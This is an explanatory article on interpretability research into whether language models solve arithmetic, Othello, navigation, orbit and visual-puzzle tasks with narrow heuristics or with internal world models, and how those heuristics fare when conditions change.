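The right-hand side must therefore be positive too, so the neuron is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The network first needs units that respond to narrower sets of inputs, which later units can combine. Some of the apparent clutter in these models results from limits on what their components can compute.

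Claude also uses the same table entries in text that isn't an arithmetic problem. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. The feature was also active in academic citations, including one for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume's year, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The citation contains no instruction to add, so the model first has to recognise that addition is needed, and the researchers could not explain how it does so.

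A rule that computes something narrow can still be useful in many situations. For example, the model can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. Given a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3, it correctly predicts 27. By default, the features for 4 + 5 make the answer "9" more likely, but when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also activate features that use 9 in the next step. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B, which appears to count months with the same machinery it uses to add numbers.

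When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But they found no such procedure when they traced its computation. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but its way of doing arithmetic developed separately, because it helped to predict numbers. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of whether it uses a tidy algorithm.

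The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those cases, the replacement model is an imperfect copy that captures a fraction of the computation. Still, two teams using different methods on different models found rules for rough size working alongside rules for final digits, so it is less likely that either team's tools created the pattern.

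### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If a model's rules were tied to the look of a prompt, a word problem should need different neurons from "226 − 68 =". Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this on three small Llama 3 models by posing the same problems as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. The format made a large difference to how often the models multiplied correctly:

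| Model | Symbols | Word problem | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% | 48% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 49% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 65% | 97% |

The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each format and looked for neurons that appeared in all three rankings. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined further down the rankings, which suggests a shared core alongside neurons specific to one format. Removing the shared neurons quickly ruined the models' arithmetic, while removing the same number of random neurons did little. For addition and subtraction, a shared set drawn from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer was nearly enough on its own, as long as the attention heads and the earlier layers stayed intact.

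The researchers then took problems that a model solved when they were written as code or in words but got wrong when they were written in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

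Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format. The result fits that conclusion, but the model had already computed the answer to the same problem in the successful run, so the copied activations may have transferred that answer to the failed run. The experiment doesn't show what went wrong in the failed run, and the fault could lie in earlier layers, where the model interprets the prompt.

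They also state that the shared neurons consistently belong to the same heuristic families in every format, which is only loosely true. The same neurons take part whatever the format, though their roles seem to shift somewhat. Between any two formats, a neuron's labels overlapped by about 75% on average, but only 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, and only 20% did for multiplication.

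### Which shortcuts come first

The other limitation that Nikankin and colleagues name is that all their models read 226 as a single token, whereas the methods people learn at school work on separate digits. A model that receives one digit at a time might learn a different method.

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024, final version 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and Llama 3.1 8B to multiply three- to five-digit numbers, using between 6,480 and 64,800 examples. They put spaces between the digits so that each became its own token, and measured accuracy separately for each digit of the answer.

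The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but the middle digits only about 10% of the time, which is no better than random guessing. Other researchers had assumed that errors would build up from right to left, as they would for a pupil who keeps forgetting to carry, which would have made the first digit among the hardest.

Deng and colleagues explain the pattern by how many digits of the question are needed to work out each digit of the answer. They define the *quality* of a shortcut as the share of problems it gets right when all the other digits are set to zero. The last digit of 27 × 38 depends only on 7 × 8 = 56, so a shortcut that uses just those two digits always gets it right. The first digit of 93 × 47 is harder, but 9 × 4 = 36 suggests that the product is near 3,600 or a little above (it is 4,371), which leaves few possibilities. The tens digit of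 47 × 56 = 2,632 depends on all four digits and a carry, so no shortcut that uses fewer digits is reliable. Accuracy was high where good two-digit shortcuts existed and low where they didn't.

Deng and colleagues infer from this match that models learn the shortcuts with the fewest digits first and more complex ones later in training. They also conclude that the models never learn the multiplication algorithm. The evidence for the order of learning seems reasonably good, although it comes from the models' answers rather than their internal workings. The broader conclusion depends on how they trained the models. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines a transformer that did learn multi-digit multiplication, after training that began with written-out steps and gradually removed them.

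### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

A bag of heuristics might also explain mistakes in tasks other than calculation. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The sure way to answer is to convert both lengths to the same unit. In logarithms, the comparison depends on a margin with two parts,

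$$M = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the units. The first quantity is larger if $M$ is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute +1.96 and the units −2, so $M$ is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly longer.

The models did well when the margin was large and much worse when it was close to zero. To find out why, the researchers tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer to the other. When Qwen3-4B compared metric lengths that were close, with the longer at most about 1.6 times the shorter, the true margin explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences. Two crude cues, which number is bigger and which unit is bigger, explained 76%. In the example, the cues point in opposite directions, and neither shows how much bigger the number or the unit is.

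As the formula shows, handling numbers and units separately always gives the right answer if both differences are measured exactly and then added. The model goes wrong because its cues are coarse. In close cases, the exact differences explained only 6% of the variation in its preferences.

Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the models by locating the parts of the activations that corresponded to the two differences and replacing them with values from other questions. The answer changed as expected more often than when they targeted the converted lengths. This supports the idea that the models handle numbers and units separately. It doesn't show that the cues are coarse, because they calculated the expected answers from the exact sum of the two differences, which is the correct rule.

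The researchers also use "heuristic" differently from Nikankin and colleagues, who apply it to the behaviour of a single neuron. They mean a cue that would sometimes give the wrong answer if used alone. They acknowledge that they haven't ruled out other explanations of the models' choices. They also didn't test reasoning models, which can write out the conversion to metres before answering.

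## How does a model trained on Othello games keep track of the board?

The board game Othello is a better test than arithmetic of whether a model built from narrow rules could also have a world model. The arithmetic studies can't show this because a sum such as 36 + 59 doesn't describe a situation that changes. In Othello, every move changes the board, and a model given only a list of moves has to work out the board from them.

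### The game and the training data

Othello has an 8×8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs, in any direction, lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns over the trapped discs. With rows A to H and columns 1 to 8, Black can open at C5, which traps the white disc on D5 against the black disc on E5 and turns it black. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

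In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, with no record of disc colours or flips, and the network had no built-in information about which squares are neighbours. Because the moves were random, training rewarded legal play rather than good play, and the best possible strategy was to divide the probability evenly among the legal moves.

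The trained network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had never seen.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so the low error depended at least partly on what the network had learned in training.

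Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because the discs were labelled black and white. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe read up to 99.6% of the squares correctly, compared with 75% with the black and white labels.

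The labels matter because the players alternate. "Mine" means black when Black is about to move, and white when White is. A probe for black discs must give high scores to "mine, Black to move" and "yours, White to move", and low scores to the other two combinations. If the network encodes the owner and the turn separately, a linear probe can only add a score for the owner to a score for the turn. It then fails for the same reason that a single neuron can't recognise every pair of digits that sum to 5.

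An accuracy of 99% would mean little if most of the board were easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that simple facts, such as who played on a square and how long ago, predict its state with about 81% accuracy without working out any flips. Garg's linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, which is 92% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. A linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, which is below the baseline, so on its own it would be no evidence that the network computes flips.

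### Changing the board inside the network

The network might not use the board to choose moves, even if a probe can read it from the activations. To test this, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish its computation. If the network uses its internal board, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal squares among them and the legal squares missing from them.

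Nanda and colleagues made the same change more simply, by adding the probe's vector for "mine" or "yours" to the running sum at each layer.

| Edit | Errors per board without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that can occur in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
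| Nanda and colleagues, adding a vector after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

No legal game leads to the boards in the second row, so the training data can't have included them, but the network still found the legal moves. This result is especially relevant to the claim that heuristics fail in new conditions, because the part of the network that turns a board into moves can evidently handle boards outside its training data.

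A network can represent the board without using it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) could read the board from a transformer with just one layer, but only deeper networks used the board to make their predictions.

Othello-GPT also seems to keep only one copy of the board that a linear probe can read. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, removed the directions their probes relied on after layer 5 (of layers 0 to 7). When they retrained the probes on what was left, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three options.

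### How the network works out who owns a square

None of this explains how the network computes the board from the list of moves, or the legal moves from the board. The students who coined the phrase "bag of heuristics" for Othello-GPT in July 2024 investigated both steps.

Part of the first step is simple and close to a general algorithm. A square is occupied if its name appears earlier in the list, except for the four central squares, which start occupied. The students found attention heads and neurons that pass this information along. Nanda and colleagues had already shown that a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads.

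Working out who owns an occupied square is harder. The students' main example was a neuron in layer 1 that follows this rule: if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are both occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". A4 is on the top edge, so a move there often captures discs further down column 4. The captured discs belong to the player who has just moved, so they are "yours" from the next player's point of view. An earlier neuron switches the rule off if B4 is still empty.

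The rule isn't always right, because a move at A4 may capture discs along the row or a diagonal instead. A working note behind the report, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, checked it in 50 games. In 37 of them, B4 and C4 ended up as "yours". In six others, B4 or C4 was empty, and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In the remaining seven, at least one of the two squares was "mine", but the neuron activated anyway and pushed it toward "yours". Later layers corrected the error in all seven games by layer 4. In one game, for instance, the probe read C4 as "yours" after layer 2, gave no clear answer after layer 3 and correctly read it as "mine" after layer 4.

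This rule is a narrow heuristic. The neuron doesn't apply the same rule to A5, B5 and C5, whereas a general algorithm would treat every column alike. The rule is also only one of several contributors, accounting for 20–25% of the shift of C4 towards "yours" between layers 0 and 1 in the position where it was first noticed.

The report conjectures that the network works out the whole board with rules like this, but the note leaves the question open. The report's other evidence was that the probe's reading of many squares swings back and forth across layers 0 to 4. Many fallible, conflicting rules would produce these swings, but so could other kinds of computation.

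### How the network picks legal moves

The students had much more evidence about the second step. A move to a square is legal if some straight line from that square contains one or more of the opponent's discs followed by one of the player's own. The students called each such arrangement a pattern and counted 1,036 of them. Each square has 15 to 18 patterns that can make a move there legal.

They then looked for neurons that detect these patterns. *othello gpt 1* (2025), a blog post by another researcher, describes one such neuron in layer 5. It activates strongly when F2 is empty, F3 is "yours" and F4 is "mine", and raises the score for a move at F2.

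To measure how well a neuron detects its patterns, the students used the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the neuron's activations that occur when one of its patterns is present, and $R$ is the share of those patterns' appearances that activate it. A perfect detector scores 1. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns. When the students also accepted neurons that serve several moves, and lowered the threshold to 0.9, coverage rose to 90.6%.

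These percentages may understate the coverage. Counting every possible line on the board gives the total of 1,036, but 76 of those lines start from the four central squares, where nobody can play. If the students counted this way, the neurons cover about 81% and 98% of the patterns that can matter.

The students then switched off the pattern neurons. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and raised the probabilities of other moves by 0.03%. The effect was specific but small, as one would expect if several neurons support each move. In layer 7, the last layer, switching off pattern neurons instead raised the move's probability by an average of 15%, so these neurons normally lower the move's probability. The students suggested that they even out the probabilities, because training rewards the network for treating all legal moves as equally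 likely.

The students also found "clock neurons", which respond to how many moves have been played, whatever those moves were. Corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game, so the move number alone helps predict which moves are legal. The students didn't establish how the network uses these neurons. Their overall impression, which they called anecdotal, was that rules often cancel one another out and the correct ones usually prevail.

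They also proposed that the 0.01% of top predictions that are illegal could come from rare positions that the network's rules handle badly. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. A simple Othello program would never make an illegal move. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves and found that it rises during the game to 7.1% at move 58. In Garg's test, the network's top choice was illegal in 1.3% of positions that followed a missed turn, compared with 0.06% of positions overall. The list of moves doesn't mark missed turns, so some of the errors may come from how the data records games.

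### Can the rules replace the network?

The students hoped to rebuild Othello-GPT by hand from the rules they had found. That would be the strongest test of their conjecture, because rules that reproduced the network's predictions could not leave out much. Two later projects tried parts of this reconstruction, with mixed results.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, tested one account of how the network flips discs. Each rule in this account specified a disc that was already "yours", a direction, and the number of discs to flip along that line. Maar matched neurons to these rules. For each move, Maar then kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. If the account were right, the network should still have flipped the correct discs. It did no better than when every neuron was averaged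 out, except in later layers, where the matching procedure had left many neurons unchanged.

Maar called this "mild evidence against" the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. The evidence is mild because the experiment covered only one specific set of rules, and Maar had checked only one example thoroughly and warned that the code might contain a bug. Keeping only the matched neurons is also a harsh test if the network needs many neurons that each contribute weakly and fit no rule neatly.

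Maar did find a mechanism that looks less like a bag of local rules. Many attention heads copy the colour of every square from earlier positions in the game, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. This produces roughly a weighted average of each square's past colours, which later parts of the layer can correct. Maar considers this account a rough approximation, and it matched the colours produced by the real attention layers on about 82% of occupied squares.

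Singh and colleagues, who include two of the students behind the 2024 report, had more success with rules. They trained decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is E2 mine?", and these trees used at most four in a row. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced well-explained neurons with their trees, layer by layer, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons instead, its performance dropped sharply.

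However, the trees took the true board state as their input. In the early layers, where the network has not finished computing the board state, the trees may have supplied information that the original neurons help to compute. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the network uses the board state than about how it computes that state.

In a finer test, Singh and colleagues chose two lines for each of the 60 playable squares, either of which could make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons for one of them. The move's probability fell by 5.7 percentage points when that line made the move legal, and by 3.1 points when the other line did. The move lost more than 90% of its probability in 29% of the first kind of case and 9% of the second. The neurons do what their trees describe, but the network still predicted the move without them in most cases, and the researchers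 conclude that it has other ways of doing so.

So rules describe a good part of how Othello-GPT chooses moves. It is much less certain that they also explain how it tracks the owner of each square, and nobody has ruled out a more compact method there. (Nor is it obvious that eight layers leave room for one.)

### Other networks and other games

The finding that models represent the board is better supported, because it holds across networks with different designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, between a third and three-quarters of the predictions were illegal. Previous training on ordinary text didn't help consistently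 and often made the results worse.

Yuan and Søgaard also found that they could map one model's internal representations closely onto another's, which suggests the models had learned much the same thing. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But two networks could resemble each other because they learned the same shortcuts, and Yuan and Søgaard don't examine how any of the models computes the board.

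In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained each network on two games with different rules. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line, so the same list of moves can lead to a different board. They used a probe trained on ordinary Othello to edit the network's internal representation of the board while it was predicting moves in the variant. This worked nearly as well as using a probe trained on the variant. The network thus stores the board in much the same form for both games, even though it has to update the board differently in each.

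The choice of training games matters too. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games from championships and other human play, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. According to a later study that Cao and colleagues summarise, this network may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board.

Networks seem particularly likely to confuse boards that have the same legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this tendency to the training task. The differences between such boards matter only for later moves, so confusing them doesn't make the next-move prediction worse, and training puts less direct pressure on the network to tell them apart.

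### One board, many rules

The rules are a proposed account of how Othello-GPT computes and uses its board, so the choice between a world model and a bag of heuristics is partly a false one. The rule about A4 needs a representation of the board, because its only known effect is to change the network's record of B4, C4 and D4. Likewise, a neuron that checks whether F3 is "yours" needs a record of who owns F3. Before the students began their project, Nanda wrote in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that many early circuits together compute one world model, which many late circuits each use.

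A shared board also makes the rules more useful. The neuron for F2, F3 and F4 doesn't need information about which of the many possible games led to the position, because the board summarises them all. This helps explain how the network could find legal moves on boards that no game can reach. Even if the network's method of computing the board is as untidy as the epicycles in Mitchell's comparison, later layers can still use the board.

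The network sometimes seems to predict moves without using its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer at which the network represented all 64 squares correctly and the first at which all its predicted moves were legal. From about move 30 onwards, the predictions were often legal at an earlier layer than the board was correct. Most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves late in the game, so a cruder rule may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions in this phase, so the network appears to use both the board and a cruder rule at once.

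The answer also depends on what counts as a world model. Chawla and colleagues' definition requires only a representation of the current situation, which Othello-GPT clearly has. A stricter definition would also require the model to represent how the situation changes, and there is some evidence that it does. Nanda and colleagues could read from the activations which discs the latest move had flipped. When they erased that information for one disc, the predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal if the disc hadn't flipped. Predicting further ahead is harder. Yuan and Søgaard's models were trained only to predict the next move, and when they were asked for two moves in a row, the error rate rose from below 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

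## Do heuristic models fail when conditions change?

The third step of the skeptics' argument is that narrow rules fail under conditions unlike those of training. It combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that a model built from heuristics has a *failure region*, a set of inputs that it gets wrong. The other is that this region is large where people use the model. If $F$ is the failure region and $D$ is the mix of inputs that the model meets in use, then

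$$\text{failure rate} = P_{x \sim D}(x \in F).$$

The bag of eight rules for multiples of 6 shows how much the two claims can differ. It always fails on the same numbers, but it misses very few of the multiples of 6 below 1,000 and nearly all of those with twelve digits. Someone who knew only that the program was a bag of heuristics could guess that it fails somewhere, but not how often it would fail for a particular user.

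### Directions through Manhattan

The most widely cited evidence of brittleness is the Manhattan study that Mims described in his column. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned trips through Manhattan into lists that gave the start, the destination and then the compass direction of each step. They trained transformers to predict the next direction. The routes all came from a map with 4,580 intersections, which the transformers never saw.

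The researchers trained one network on shortest paths between two points (2.9 million routes), another on shortest paths on maps with random traffic delays (31 million), and a third on random walks, which took an arbitrary turn at every intersection (91 million).

All three did well on new pairs of places. Between 96% and 99% of their routes used only real streets and ended at the destination, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible.

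The researchers then added detours. At each step, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, and the network had to find its way from its new position. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
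| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The team gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced. It did not close 1% of the streets, as popular accounts, including Mims's column, describe. The difference matters because a 1% chance per turn adds up over a trip. The shortest-path routes average about 38 turns, so roughly a third of them should contain at least one replaced turn. The share of failed routes rose from 1% to 31%, so a single replaced turn was apparently enough to make most of the affected routes fail.

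Only two of the three networks were this severely brittle. Detours barely affected the network trained on random walks until they made up most of the trip. A likely reason is that its training data included routes that wandered through every part of the city, whereas the shortest-path network's data included no trips that went the wrong way and recovered. The random-walk network also had more data and was much larger than the shortest-path network. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on routes with traffic was just as large and did worst.

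### The impossible streets

The study's other famous result is a map of Manhattan with streets that could not exist. The researchers reconstructed this map from routes rather than finding it inside a network. They asked for routes between 6,400 random pairs of places and wrote an algorithm to draw a map that fit the answers. The algorithm started with the real intersections and drew a real street wherever a route followed one. When a route took a turn that didn't exist, the algorithm invented a street from that intersection to another within half a mile, choosing the one that let the route continue legally for as long as possible. Some invented streets had labels such as "northwest" but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers.

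The team tested whether a few random errors could have produced the strange map even if the network had learned the city's layout accurately. They took correct routes and relabelled turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the network's map was, so random errors alone did not explain the network's mistakes.

However, the map that the researchers chose to display came from the random-walk network, which withstood detours. (The maps for the other two networks were also incoherent.) A network can therefore produce an absurd map of the city and still cope with nearly every detour. The absurd map is evidence that a failure region exists, but a separate measurement showed that the region matters very little to a passenger using this network.

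The researchers also tested the networks more directly by checking whether they allowed the same onward turns after two different routes to the same corner, with the same destination, as they should. The random-walk network did so in only half the situations tested, and the other two networks in 10% or less. These scores depend on how probable a turn must be to count as allowed. When the threshold was 10% instead of the usual 1%, the random-walk network's score fell to 16%. At one in a million it rose to 99%, but the network then accepted so many turns that it could seldom tell different places apart. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such thresholds sensitive and proposes a test that doesn't need them.

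### Othello-GPT passes the same test

Vafa and colleagues gave the two Othello networks from Li and colleagues a similar test, replacing some of their moves with other legal ones. When each move had a 10% chance of being replaced, the network trained on championship games completed 5% of its games legally. The network trained on random games completed 97%, and it did just as well when half its moves were replaced.

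The network trained on random games is Othello-GPT, the original "bag of heuristics". So the best-known example of a bag passed the kind of test that people usually cite to show that bags are brittle. In both experiments, the robust networks were the ones with varied training. Nobody has looked inside the Manhattan networks to see whether they use narrow rules, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the method of computation matters. But Othello-GPT does show that a network can choose moves largely by local rules and keep working when someone interferes with the game.

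### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested a different kind of change, in which the situation stays the same but the question is new. Kepler could predict where the planets would be, and Newton's law of gravitation later explained why and answered questions that Kepler's geometry could not. The study examined whether a network that learns to predict the planets' positions, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's law.

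They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives the size of that force as

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. If the network had been using something like this law to predict positions, a few examples should have been enough for it to work out the forces.

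Its predictions were poor. To find out what law they implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They applied it to five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. Another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. As a check, they repeated the procedure with a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law all five times.

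A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit, so positions reveal very little about a planet's mass, and one might object that the network could not have succeeded. The researchers partly addressed this by giving the network two force readings from each system it was tested on. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it did no better.

This is what the researchers mean by *task-specific heuristics*. The network behaves as if it had a different makeshift law for each set of data, when one law would cover them all. The result is good evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law to the new task, but weaker evidence that it contains five other laws. The five formulas came from a single trained network, and symbolic regression will return some formula even for predictions that follow no neat law.

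The same paper also reports a more encouraging result from Othello. The researchers trained a transformer that had already learned to predict legal moves to predict which colour had more discs on the board. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an identical network that hadn't learned Othello first. What it had learned about the game evidently helped with the new task, even though it tended, like other Othello networks, to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

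### What behaviour can reveal about the method

Both studies infer heuristics mostly from the networks' behavior. The Manhattan researchers also used a probe, which identified the current intersection correctly at least 91% of the time in all three networks, including the two that failed on detours. But they didn't trace how any network computed its turns, and the orbit study didn't identify any rules inside its network. Vafa and colleagues cite the studies by Nikankin and by the Othello students to support their interpretation.

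Failure in new conditions doesn't by itself show that a model uses a bag of heuristics, because lookup tables and faulty algorithms fail too. A network might even represent the right quantities but fail to use them when researchers train it on a new task with little data. The arithmetic and Othello studies provide stronger evidence about a model's method because researchers could switch off particular neurons and see which answers changed.

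### Shortcuts in visual puzzles

The networks in these experiments each learned one narrow subject. In a Santa Fe Institute study, Beger, Yi and colleagues including Melanie Mitchell (2025) looked for shortcuts in general-purpose reasoning models. Their paper, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used 480 puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

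The researchers asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for both the finished grid and the rule. o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles when the grids were given as tables of numbers, with a digit for each colour, while people who saw the puzzles as pictures solved 73%.

The stated rules were less impressive. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Among the correct answers, about 27% of those from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was either unintended or wrong, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. (The human figure is nearer 9% if one leaves out rules that were missing or too unclear to classify.)

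The next table uses the published counts to check whether these shortcuts are brittle. It compares how often a model solved the new grid when it stated the intended rule and when it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the examples.

| Model | Correct with the intended rule | Correct with an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% |

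The gap is about 40 percentage points for every model. Some of it may arise because harder puzzles lead to both shortcuts and mistakes, but we would also expect a gap if shortcuts often stop working on the next example. Shortcuts still work fairly often, so a score based only on answers can hide them.

It is less certain that the models solved the puzzles by the rules they stated. In over 90% of the cases the team examined, the grid matched the rule. But Claude 3.5 Haiku gave correct sums with a false account of how it had added them, so a match between rule and answer doesn't prove that the model used the rule. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they had to work from tables of digits.

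Beger and colleagues also tested a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on the public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a harder set of the same kind. They replaced the digits in the puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@". The digits are arbitrary labels, so the change should make no difference to a solver that works with shapes and positions. Accuracy fell from about 79% to 65%, so the model relied on the digits to some extent but kept about four-fifths of its score without them.

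A model can also look less capable than it is when it finds the right rule but makes mistakes applying it. This often happened with o3 when the puzzles were given as images. It stated the intended rule 40% of the time but produced the right grid only 29% of the time.

### More examples, fewer failures

Most tests of this kind use only a few grids per rule, so a model can pass with a shortcut that happens to work on those grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tried, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. In many puzzles, it evidently had a method that worked for only some of the grids.

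They also trained a very small network, with 18 million parameters, directly on the puzzles. With three examples of each rule, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, more than any of the large models had managed with three. The network's design was the same both times. The extra examples may have given it better shortcuts or something closer to the real rules, and we can't tell which from the scores. Either way, it failed on far fewer puzzles, so one trained network's failure rate isn't a permanent limit on that kind of network.

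### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025, and many readers took it as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. The researchers tested models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

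Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail at around eight, which take 255. Giving the models a correct algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The models also started to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they were well below their output limits.

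*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the tests had mistaken an inability to write out long solutions for an inability to reason, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. Both objections are right about the largest puzzles. A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, so the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move. In the river-crossing puzzle, six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. But a tower of eight disks leaves about 250 tokens per move, and Claude also failed to get three pairs across the river, which is possible in 11 moves. The objections therefore explain only part of the collapse.

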